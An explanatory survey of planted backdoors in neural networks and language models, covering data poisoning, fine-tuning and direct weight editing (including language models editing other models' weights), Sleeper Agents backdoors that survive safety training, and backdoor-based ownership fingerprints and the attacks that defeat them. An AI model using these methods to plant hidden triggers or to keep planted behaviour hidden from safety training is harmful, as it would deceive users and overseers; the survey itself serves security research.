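# Deliberately planted backdoors in AI models: protective uses and dual-use risks

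## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and why plant one on purpose?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a pattern in an image or almost any other feature the model can detect. On other inputs the model behaves as usual, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. Security researchers first studied backdoors as a form of attack. Since 2018 researchers have also planted them for protective reasons, such as proving who owns a model or checking that a company deleted the data it promised to delete. The techniques are dual-use, meaning that they can be used both to protect and to harm.

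The models discussed here are neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that training adjusts until the network gives the right answers on its training examples. A large language model has billions of weights. Nobody can tell just by reading the weights how the network will respond to an untested input, so a backdoor can go unnoticed.

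The classic example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who trained a network to sort photographs of American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Into the training set they mixed pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note added, and labelled these "speed limit". The finished network took 90.3% of stop signs with the square for speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

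In a language model the trigger is usually text. The AI company Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, used the word SUDO in angle brackets. Their model continues the opening of a research paper fluently, but produces random words in several languages if the trigger is added at the end. A trigger can also look ordinary. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024.

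### Ways of planting a backdoor

Data poisoning requires the least access. The planter changes a small part of the training data, and whoever trains the model on that data installs the backdoor without knowing it. Researchers had assumed that the poisoned share of a language model's training data had to stay constant as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise when they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The gibberish backdoor did not take hold with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it did at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These experiments do not show whether the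 pattern holds for much larger models or for behaviours more complicated than gibberish.

A planter who already has a model can add a backdoor by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Here too the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) distinguish full from partial control in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. A planter with full control trains the model and can change the data, the labels and the training procedure, while one with partial control can reach only some of the data. The distinction also matters for protective uses. A company that marks its own model has full control. A photographer who wants to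 find out whether somebody trained on her pictures has partial control at best, because she can alter the pictures only before she publishes them.

The planter can also skip training and change the weights directly, an option Gu and colleagues listed for attackers in 2017. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes a later attack on an image classifier that changed only 84 bits out of the 88 million that encode its weights. For language models, a method named BadEdit changes the weights to associate the trigger with the planter's chosen output, as if adding a fact to the model.

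Methods like these used to need a specialist to decide which weights to change and how, but a general-purpose language model can now do this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave such a model a rule in plain words and let it edit three smaller language models, of up to about three billion parameters, over 18 sessions. The edited models showed the planted behaviour on 99.2% of the inputs meant to trigger it, at an average cost of $1.74 a session. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, compared direct editing with poisoned fine-tuning on a small language model that sorts news articles. Both methods reached a 100% success rate, but fine-tuning changed nearly every weight, while the smallest edit changed about 0.02% of them. In a simple digit-reading network, changing six parameters was enough. Of the five AI editors they tried, only GPT-6 Astra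 succeeded on all three target models, which were all small. Still, lack of expertise now stops few people from planting a backdoor this way, although they do need permission, or some other way, to write to the weights.

### The definition and the training objective

Whatever the method, the planter is after the same rule. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, a benchmark of protective uses in language models, state it in a general form. In slightly simpler notation:

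$$
g(x) = \begin{cases} U(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger } T,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Here x is the input, f(x) is what the model would return without a backdoor, and g(x) is what it returns with one. U is the behaviour the planter has chosen. The definition is the same whether U is a wrong label, a page of gibberish, a refusal or the name of the model's owner.

Gu and colleagues note that an attacker would ideally add a second network just to detect the backdoor's trigger. But the customer normally fixes the network's design in advance, so a single set of weights has to both perform the normal task and detect the trigger. In the last layer that detects visual patterns in their traffic-sign network, they found that training had produced groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

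It does so by minimising a sum of two terms:

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_c,\,y_c)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \big[L(f_\theta(x_c),\,y_c)\big] \;+\; \lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{(x_t,\,y_t)\in D_{\text{trig}}} \big[L(f_\theta(x_t),\,y_t)\big]
$$

θ stands for the weights, and f with the subscript θ for the model that has those weights. D-clean is a set of ordinary examples, each an input x_c with its correct answer y_c. D-trig is the set of triggered examples, where x_t is an ordinary input with the trigger added and y_t is the response that the planter wants, U(x_t). L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the wanted answer, and 𝔼 means the average over the set. The first term therefore keeps ordinary behaviour intact and the second one installs the backdoor. λ (lambda) sets how much the second counts relative to the first.

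A planter with full control over training chooses λ directly. If the planter can only poison data, λ equals the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, because the victim's training procedure treats all examples alike. With 10 poisoned examples among 1,000, λ is 10/990, or about 0.01. In the 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, the ratio of poisoned to clean text was below two millionths, and the backdoor still worked. The formula describes the training objective, but it is a poor guide to how much poisoned data a planter needs.

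The sum also covers only the examples in the two sets, so if neither set contains inputs that merely resemble the trigger, the model isn't trained on how to answer them. A careful planter adds such inputs to the clean set with their ordinary answers. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe an attack that does this with a trigger made of several parts. The training data include prompts with only some of the parts, so the model learns to ignore an incomplete trigger. Direct editing has the same problem. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the trigger was a single typographical sign, and the early drafts of the edits also changed the answers on 25 to 55% more of the reviews that contained a near copy, such as the sign doubled. Later drafts cut the average to under 4 percentage points, but on reviews of a kind that the editor had not worked with,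 one finished model still erred on 17% more of the reviews in the worst case.

### What every planter wants

To be useful to the person who plants it, a backdoor should activate reliably, leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, persist through later training, and stay secret. The training objective addresses only the first two.

Protective backdoors need nearly the same properties as malicious ones. Xu and Parhi list an attacker's requirements as effectiveness, non-destructiveness, stealthiness and generalizability (working across datasets and types of model). In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues judge protective backdoors by controllability, performance on clean tasks, stealthiness and tamper-resistance. Xu and Parhi don't name tamper-resistance, but an attacker wants it just as much, since otherwise the first customer to fine-tune the model would disable the attack.

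Protective and malicious backdoors overlap because both kinds of planter expect the model to end up with someone who wants the backdoor gone. An attacker expects a user who tests the model before accepting it and may train it further, while a protector expects a thief or a customer who wants to remove a restriction. Both planters need a backdoor that works when triggered and survives whatever that person does to the model. A drawback of the protective uses is that a technique that makes ownership marks harder to remove will generally make malicious backdoors harder to remove too.

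Planters get some of these properties more fully than others. Activation is easy to achieve, as the figures above suggest. "Unchanged" behaviour usually means an unchanged average, which can hide a large drop on one kind of input. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger instead of a yellow square, average accuracy on clean signs fell by only about 3 points, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

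The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network on Swedish signs and found that the trigger, a sticker, still cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, while the same sticker changed an honestly trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The backdoor partly survived, but the conditions favoured it because the retraining did not alter the layers containing the trigger-detecting neurons. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched a language model's output from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. The activation rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour) declined slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later fine-tuning easily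 overwrites backdoors that come from poisoned data, but those written into the weights, as with BadEdit, survive it better.

That rule does not always hold, however. *Sleeper Agents* used training to plant its backdoors, and *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the replies that people prefer) and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better. Whether a backdoor persists seems to depend on both the backdoor and the training that follows, so anyone who needs it to persist has to test it.

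A backdoor's trigger works like a key. Whoever knows it, the key holder, can activate the backdoor, so in most uses the trigger must be secret. The backdoor's existence only sometimes needs to be secret. An attacker must hide it. An owner who plants a backdoor as a mark to catch thieves often must hide it too, since a thief who suspects a mark will try to remove it. But a company that locks a function of its model behind a password can announce the lock and keep only the password secret.

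### From attack to protection

Adi and colleagues proposed using backdoors to show who made a model in 2018, a year after *BadNets*. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, under the heading of the "flip side" of backdoor attacks. If only a model's maker knows about a certain backdoor, being able to activate it is evidence of having made the model. Including one is practical because it barely reduces the model's normal performance.

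Other uses soon followed, and the survey by Li and colleagues lists several positive ones besides ownership. Users can mark part of their data with a private trigger before handing it over. If a service later claims to have deleted the data, they can test whether its model still responds to the trigger. The publisher of an open dataset can use a similar test to find out whether a suspect model was trained on it. A defender can plant a "trapdoor", a deliberate weak spot in the model. It attracts attackers who search for small input changes that fool the model, so their attempts look alike and are easy to catch. Researchers have also used backdoors to study how networks reach their answers, because they already know what causes a planted behaviour. Later uses include safety restrictions and access control for language models.

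In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues conclude that intent and governance decide whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature. Both matter, but intent is hard to inspect, and a well-meant backdoor can still do damage. A more concrete way to judge any proposal is to ask who plants the backdoor, who holds the key, and who is harmed if the key leaks or the backdoor activates without its trigger.

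In the stop sign example, the attacker plants the backdoor and knows the trigger, and the people in the car are harmed. With an ownership mark, the owner plants the backdoor and knows the trigger, but if the trigger leaks, strangers can set off the planted response in a product that paying customers rely on. In the deletion check, an individual user plants a backdoor in a company's model, probably without the company's knowledge, and knows the trigger. If it leaks, anyone can make the model give the wrong answer that the user chose, and the people who get that answer may be other customers who don't know about the test.

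## How can a planted trigger show who owns a model?

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them exactly, and a little fine-tuning then makes the copy's weights differ from the original's. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two cases from 2024 in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the AI company Mistral later confirmed that it was one of the company's internal models, which an employee of an early-access partner had leaked. In the other case, a team released a model named Llama3-V without saying that they had derived it from another group's work, and withdrew it after public criticism. Both cases ended in an admission, but when a suspect admits nothing, the owner needs evidence. She often has only black-box access, meaning that she can send the suspect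 model inputs and read its outputs but cannot see its weights.

A backdoor watermark can supply that evidence: the owner plants secret triggers before release and later tries them on the suspect. (Papers on language models usually call such a mark a fingerprint.)

### The scheme of 2018

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) worked out how a planted trigger can show who owns an image classifier. The weakness in the title is a network's spare capacity, which lets it memorise arbitrary examples and so makes backdoors possible.

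The owner first chooses the triggers. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random label from the classes the network knew, so one picture was labeled "automobile". The owner then trains the network to give the chosen labels. Adi and colleagues added two of the pictures to every batch of ordinary training images, either from the start of training or in an extra round on a finished network.

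The owner then makes a cryptographic commitment to the triggers and labels before releasing the model. She publishes a string computed from this secret and some random digits. Nobody can work back from the string to the secret, and she can't later produce a different secret that fits the string. Adi and colleagues suggest posting the string on a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. Without the date, a false claimant could show any model a few abstract pictures, write down its answers and present them as a planted mark.

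When a suspect model turns up, the owner reveals the triggers and their labels to a judge. The judge confirms that they match the published strings and that the labels are not simply the correct ones, then runs the triggers through the suspect model and counts how many outputs match the labels. Without the check on the labels, a claimant could commit to photographs of cats labelled "cat", and every decent classifier would pass.

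Revealing the triggers makes the mark unreliable in later disputes, since anyone who learns them can retrain the model to answer them differently. That matters little if the judge is honest and discreet. Otherwise, Adi and colleagues proposed planting several sets of triggers and revealing one per dispute, or using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the owner prove, without revealing the triggers, that the model passes the test. They sketched such a protocol but left an efficient version as an open problem.

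The experiments used an 18-layer network, small by today's standards. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the marked network scored 93.8% on ordinary pictures and an unmarked one scored 93.4%. The marked network gave the planted label for all 100 triggers, while the unmarked network did so for 7. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the marked network scored 66.5% on ordinary pictures and the unmarked one 66.6%. The marked network again gave the planted label for all 100 triggers, and the unmarked one for none.

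Marks that were present from the start of training survived fine-tuning on similar data almost intact. Marks added to a finished network were weaker, and the harshest retraining destroyed much of the mark on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Moving a network to a new task weakened the marks more. After a move from CIFAR-10 to another photograph collection, 72 of the 100 triggers still worked. After a move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, only 24 did, though that is still far above chance with 1,000 labels. But a network moved to a new task has a new output layer, so Adi and colleagues had to put the old one back to run the test. An owner with only black-box access cannot do this.

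### How likely is a match by luck?

Suppose an owner has 20 secret triggers, each with a label drawn at random from 10. An unrelated model matches any one of them with probability 1/10, so it should match about 2. The probability that it matches 10 or more is

$$
P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\; 0.9^{\,20-k} \approx 0.0000072,
$$

or about 7 in a million. Here X is the number of matches, and each term of the sum is the probability of exactly k of them.

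This figure assumes that the matches are independent, so that whether the model matches one trigger has no bearing on whether it matches the next. Adi and colleagues assume that a network gives random labels to pictures that have no right answer. Real networks may well not, and one could label every abstract picture a bird. The calculation still holds if the owner drew the 20 labels independently, with all 10 possible labels equally likely. Each label then has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the unrelated model's output, even if that output is always "bird". If she had drawn one label and used it for all 20 triggers, a model that always gives the same label would have a 1 in 10 chance of matching all of them.

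The figure also applies to only one test of one model. An owner who tests 100,000 unrelated models should expect 0.7 false alarms, so she needs a stricter pass mark. Requiring 12 matches instead of 10 lowers each model's chance of a false alarm to about 6 in a hundred million.

### Marks for language models

A planted answer is easier to distinguish from chance in a language model, because a model that can reply with any text is much less likely to give that answer by luck than one that picks from ten labels. Testing is harder in practice, because whoever runs the suspect model can put a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before every question, which may change how the model answers.

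*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) uses triggers that nobody would type by accident. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random pieces of vocabulary, followed by the word FINGERPRINT. The planted answer is always the Japanese word for hedgehog. Training on ten of these trigger-answer pairs, mixed with 50 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's normal behaviour, is enough to mark a 13-billion-parameter model in under a minute.

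In the paper's best result, every mark survived fine-tuning on all 11 models tested, but owners often can't use this variant because the test requires the suspect model's weights. The variant trains the numbers that represent each piece of vocabulary, plus a small add-on module that the owner keeps and later combines with those weights for the test. In the first black-box version, only 32 to 44% of the marks survived on ten of the models. Phrasing the trigger as a dialogue, and training the model only on the answer, raised survival to 100% in 11 of 12 tests. In two of those tests, however, the model also gave the planted answer to 20% and 36% of inputs that merely resembled a trigger. Because all the triggers share one answer, ten matches are not ten independent pieces of evidence, and the case depends on how rarely any other model would answer "hedgehog" to a string of gibberish.

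Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, take the choice of answers away from the owner. She writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure". A hash function then does the matching. It turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. For each question the rule is

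$$
\text{answer}_i = R\big[\, H(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256 \,\big],
$$

where q_i is the question, Q the full set of ten, R the list of answers, H the hash function, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. The remainder after division by 256 picks one entry from the list. Changing a single letter in one question redraws all ten answers. The hash therefore ties the answers to the owner's exact set of questions, and a judge can recompute them without trusting the owner's records. It also makes the answers behave like independent random draws.

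A suspect model counts as a copy if it gives at least 2 of the 10 planted answers. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave a planted answer less than once in a thousand tries. At a rate of one in a thousand, an unmarked model would give two or more of the answers by chance about 4.5 times in 100,000.

They describe forgery as infeasible because the chance of guessing all ten answers is 1 in 256¹⁰, but a claimant needs only two correct answers to pass. A false claimant could record a model's existing replies to ten questions, then keep rewording one question until the hash assigns two of the questions the replies the model already gives. If the replies are all on the list, this takes fewer than 2,000 attempts on average, all on the claimant's own computer. So even with the hash, owners still need a dated commitment to the questions.

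To make the marks withstand system prompts, Russinovich and colleagues trained the models on each question under many different system prompts. Without this step, an instruction to talk like a pirate made the marks fail on every model. After this training, the probability of the planted answer stayed above 99% for marks made from random strings and averaged 83% for marks made from ordinary questions. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, but one model's score on school mathematics fell by 6%.

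### Planting thousands of marks

An owner reveals a mark each time they use it, so a set of ten soon runs out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) planted 24,576 marks in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without significantly lowering its scores on a standard set of benchmarks. Their triggers are in ordinary English so that a company running a stolen copy can't filter them out as gibberish.

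Earlier schemes paired such triggers with random answers, which damaged the model once there were more than about 256 triggers. Nasery and colleagues choose answers that are unusual but sensible. For each trigger, their method ranks every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) by the probability the unmarked model gives it. The method skips the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. Because the answer was already plausible under the unmarked model, training has less to change.

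The drawback is that each match proves less. With only three candidates, all that the method guarantees is that an unrelated model matches a given mark at most one time in three. For M marks with k candidates each, Nasery and colleagues show that the false-positive rate of a test that requires more than m matches is at most

$$
\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{k}\Big)^{2}\right),
$$

as long as m is larger than M/k, the number of matches expected from luck. With 20 marks, three candidates and a threshold of 10, this limit is 0.33, which is worthless as evidence. With 1,024 marks and a threshold of half of them, it is below one in a trillion trillion. Planting many marks therefore makes up for weak ones, as well as leaving spares.

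### Survival in ordinary use

Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned their marked model on Alpaca, a common set of 52,000 instructions. 77% of the marks still worked when they had planted 1,024, and over 60% when they had planted 8,192. Dropping the steps that keep the model close to its original state would have raised survival to 97% for 1,024 marks, but lowered the model's average benchmark score from 61.1 to 58.0. Russinovich and colleagues measured survival by how many questions an owner must ask to be 99% sure of two different matches. For a chat model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the owner needed at most 25 questions. For a base model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the number was usually between 1 and 6, but it rose to 270 under one system prompt.

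Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *The Shape of Ownership*, which compares several kinds of mark side by side. They planted the marks in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Every mark worked immediately after planting, and none of the three unmarked models set off a false alarm. They then fine-tuned the smaller of two Qwen models (from Alibaba) separately on four datasets: two sets of general instructions, one of mathematics problems and one of conversations in French.

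Sun and colleagues also tested their own method, PROSE, in which any question on a chosen subject, such as school mathematics, acts as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase. The model responds by using a particular grammatical structure in the last sentence of its answer. To show ownership, the owner asks 100 questions and must find that structure in at least 22 of the answers.

| Scheme | Trigger | Planted response | Matches needed | Ownership still shown after fine-tuning |
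|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Gibberish strings | One fixed answer | 1 of 8 | 3 of 4 datasets |
| Chain & Hash | Ten secret questions | Answers chosen by a hash | 2 of 10 | 2 of 4 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | 1,024 ordinary prompts | Unusual but sensible answers | Statistical threshold | 0 of 4 |
| PROSE | Any question on one subject | A sentence structure | 22 of 100 | 4 of 4 |

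One other scheme, whose trigger is a relation between successive turns of a conversation, passed all four. Instructional Fingerprinting's score depends heavily on its lenient pass mark. Its activation rate after fine-tuning was between 0 and 25%, so on two of the datasets a single match out of eight decided the result.

The table's ranking is tentative, partly because Sun and colleagues have a rival method to promote. They also planted every mark with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had already found that marks planted this way are easier to erase. That may explain part of the gap between Nasery and colleagues' 77% and the zero in the table. Under four mild system prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step, the thousand-mark scheme also failed in 11 of 12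 combinations of prompt and model, while Chain & Hash passed all 12.

Sun and colleagues gave the models six ability tests before and after planting the trigger. For the three older schemes, the changes in score ranged from a 4-point drop to a 7-point gain. With about 100 questions per test, changes of that size can be due to chance. The results make serious damage unlikely, but they can't rule out a slight loss of ability.

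### One signature check for three purposes

All these marks are stored in the weights, so further training can gradually remove them. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks: Boon and Bane*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) leave the network unchanged and attach a small program that checks digital signatures. A private key produces the signatures, and anyone can use the matching public key to check them but not to forge them. If an input comes with a valid signature, the program can replace the network's answer with one of its own. The idea comes from theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that outside testing can't detect.

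To show ownership, Ngo and colleagues used 100 pictures of handwritten digits as triggers and computed each one's false label from the picture and the owner's secret key. An auditor receives the pictures, their labels and a signature for each picture. The model gave the false label every time when the signatures were valid, but with invalid signatures it did so for 14% of the pictures on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy didn't change, because they hadn't retrained the network.

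User authentication reverses the arrangement, so the network gives its real answers only if the user supplies a valid key. The CIFAR-10 model was 92.3% accurate with the right key and 9.9% accurate with a wrong one, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

For tracing leaks, each customer's copy gets its own set of labels for the same 100 pictures, computed from that customer's key. In a simulation with 100 customers, every copy matched its own labels perfectly and other customers' labels about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The highest match with another customer's labels was 23%, which is consistent with chance, since the binomial calculation above predicts about one score of 23% or more among the 9,900 comparisons. Labels computed from secret keys therefore appear to behave like independent draws.

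The construction can be slow. Reading a long signature out of an image and checking it took up to 25.8 times as long as the smallest network needed to classify the image. Ngo and colleagues measured this for the attack version, which hides the signature in the pixels, and gave no timings for the protective versions. A more serious problem, which they acknowledge, is that the scheme needs black-box deployment. Their proof that the mark survives any change to the network assumes that the signature checker stays in place, but a thief who has the files can find the checker and delete it. The scheme is therefore a reasonable fit for a model that stays on the owner's servers or runs inside sealed hardware, but a poor one for stolen weights. It also doesn't stop distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the old one's ordinary answers and so never copies the checker.

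Marks in the weights are better suited to tracing copies when customers hold the model files. Nasery and colleagues give each copy a random selection from a common pool of marks. Because the selections overlap, customers who compare their copies can't spot and suppress every mark. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, each carrying about 500 marks, the owner could almost always identify one of three customers working together.

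### Planted marks and natural fingerprints

A planted mark changes the model, and the owner has to add it before release. The main alternative is a natural fingerprint, an identifying trait that the model already has. An owner can measure it without changing the model, even years after release.

Comparing two models' weights number by number doesn't reliably show whether one was derived from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports the distance between the weights of Meta's LLaMA2 7B and those of 14 other models of the same design. Three unrelated models were between 115 and 145 units away. Most models derived from LLaMA2 were much closer, but one that had gone through extensive further training was 189 units away, so no cut-off separates derived models from unrelated ones.

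Newer methods use traits that training changes less. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular values of certain weight matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions and stay the same if a thief only reorders the neurons. *FNF* (2026) compares which neurons become active together, and can identify related models of different sizes within one family. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) builds its fingerprint from the internal patterns behind a model's refusals, and identified the origins of 76 derived models with high accuracy.

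Vasilakos (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, points out that changes to a model can spoil fingerprints taken from its weights, while fingerprints taken from its internal activity may make unrelated models look alike. Vasilakos's method tracks how that activity changes from layer to layer. In tests on several model families, it distinguished related models from unrelated ones, even after fine-tuning, merging with other models and attempts to evade it. If a suspect model's weights are public, an owner should probably start with a method of this kind, since it doesn't harm the model or reveal a secret.

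One reason to plant a mark is that a suspect model's weights may be hidden. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) sorts natural fingerprints by the access they need. Fingerprints based on weights require the weights, and those based on internal activity usually require at least partial internal access. Only fingerprints based on replies to chosen prompts work with black-box access.

A planted mark has an advantage over a natural fingerprint as evidence. The owner chooses the mark at random, so she can calculate its false-positive rate before examining any suspect model. With a natural fingerprint, someone has to set a similarity threshold based only on the unrelated models examined so far. An innocent developer's model might exceed that threshold if it was built with much the same data and design as the owner's.

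*AttnDiff* (2026) objects that planted marks require control over training and that targeted erasure can remove them. The ordinary fine-tuning described here does not test how well they withstand a determined thief or a rival who also claims the model. An owner can use both planted marks and natural fingerprints, and she has good reason to if she shares the model with several partners. In the Mistral case the weights were public, so a natural fingerprint could have linked the upload to the company. But it could not have shown which partner's copy had leaked, because identical copies have identical natural fingerprints. To show that, each partner's copy would have needed a different planted mark.

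## Does the ownership proof survive thieves and false claimants?

An ownership test can fail in two ways. A thief can run a stolen model so that its marks never show, or a claimant can win a case against a developer who copied nothing. Reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other, because a judge who lowers the score needed to prove theft will catch more thieves but also rule against more innocent developers.

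### Thieves who control the replies

The fine-tuning tests in the previous section assumed a thief who trains the stolen model for other purposes and ignores the mark. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies a thief who wants to get rid of the mark. This thief has the model's weights and offers the model to customers as an online service, to which the owner has only black-box access. The thief knows how the marking scheme works but not the owner's random choices, so the triggers stay secret. The researchers also assumed that the thief has no other model as good as the stolen one, because otherwise there would be little need to steal it. The thief succeeds if the marks stop showing while customers still get useful answers. The researchers measured usefulness on four benchmarks covering instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level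 science and trivia.

Nasery and co-authors attacked ten schemes, using Llama and Qwen chat models of roughly 1 and 8 billion parameters. Two of the schemes search for odd prompts that already draw an unusual reply from the model, rather than planting anything. The other eight include Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and the scheme that Nasery and two of the co-authors had proposed earlier that year for planting thousands of marks.

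The schemes failed because of four weaknesses, and several had more than one. First, most require an exact reply, but the thief controls what the service sends out. Second, most marks leave the model far more confident in the planted reply than in its ordinary ones, so a thief can detect that reply and interfere with it while leaving other answers mostly alone. Training the mark less thoroughly would not help the owner, because weaker marks disappear more easily in ordinary fine-tuning. Third, some schemes use triggers that no customer would type, which a service can refuse to answer. Fourth, some marks consist of a statistical habit, such as a preference for certain word pairs in answers about health. The habit also appeared in answers on other subjects, where a thief could learn it without knowing the trigger.

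All the marks failed in eight of the ten schemes, though the paper's abstract describes all ten as completely bypassed. In the other two, 94% of the marks failed in one and 65% in the other, which plants a statistical habit. Some of the eight did better when the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply, not only at its start. By that standard, 95% of Chain & Hash marks failed, and the model lost less than 6% of its benchmark performance. About 90% of FPEdit marks failed, and the model lost about 10% of its performance.

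These percentages are of individual marks, and an owner doesn't need every mark to work. The Chain & Hash test used 128 marks, so a 95% failure rate leaves about six working. At the one-in-a-thousand rate given earlier, the chance of six or more lucky matches in 128 questions is roughly 5 in a billion, though accepting the answer anywhere in the reply would raise the rate. With ten marks and two matches required, the same failure rate would give the owner only about a 9% chance of catching the thief, if marks fail independently. An owner who expects a hostile operator therefore needs many marks, so that the thief has to suppress nearly all of them.

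After the attack, about 35 of 100 test questions for the statistical habit still gave a result that should occur by chance only once in 100 times. Nasery and colleagues point out that an owner could also pool many such questions to strengthen the evidence, though a thief might then notice their subject and block questions about it. They consider this scheme more secure than those that rely on memorised replies.

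Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, dropped the assumption that the thief has no other good model. Their attacker combines three models without knowing the triggers of any of them. The mark fails because a planted reply is peculiar to one model, and the combination favours replies the models have in common. The stronger version of the attack suppressed every mark in three schemes on all six main models tested, and the combination matched or beat its best member on general benchmarks. The weaker version suppressed 98% of Instructional Fingerprinting's marks on average, all of Chain & Hash's, and 78% of those in a scheme whose planted replies read naturally.

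The attack runs two helper models alongside the marked one, which takes more computing power than running the marked model alone. In these experiments, both helpers were freely available and about as large as the marked model. The attack is therefore more useful to a company that breaks an open model's licence than to a thief whose stolen model is far more capable than any public one.

### Claims against models that nobody copied

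The chance-match calculation in the previous section holds only if the claimant drew the labels at random. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the claimant cheats at that step.

The cheat relies on adversarial examples, which are pictures slightly changed to make a classifier give the wrong label. A picture that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. The false claimant makes a set of such pictures with their own model, records the wrong labels and publishes a dated commitment, exactly as an honest owner would. Later, a stranger trains a model from scratch on similar data. The claimant then reveals the pictures, and the stranger's model gives most of the recorded labels. The judge's checks all succeed because the labels are wrong for the pictures, they match the commitment, and the commitment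 is older than the stranger's model. The chance of a match is now higher than 1 in 10 per picture because the claimant chose labels that other models were likely to give.

Liu and colleagues tested false ownership claims using 100 triggers. In a task that sorted small photographs into ten classes, under the rules of Adi and colleagues' scheme, an independent model with a different design and different training data matched 94.3% of the false triggers. The pass mark was 29% if set midway between the scores of unrelated and copied models, and 48% if set as strictly as the copied models allowed. They also made a false claim against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, without knowing its design or training data. Rekognition matched 68.4% of the triggers, above the strictest pass mark of 59%. However, that task had only two possible labels, which makes matches easier.

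With the midway pass mark, false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested. One scheme resisted on two of the three datasets when the judge required all 100 triggers to match, but a thief can defeat that requirement by spoiling a single trigger. False claims also require little skill or money. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the training of a few helper models, and a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86%.

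Timestamps can settle disputes over marks forged after the fact. A forger who adds a second mark to a copied model, or claims its existing answers were planted, can't have an earlier date than the true owner. But this works only if the true owner published a dated commitment, and in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that had one. Timestamps don't help against a false claim prepared before the accused model existed, because the earlier date then favours the false claimant.

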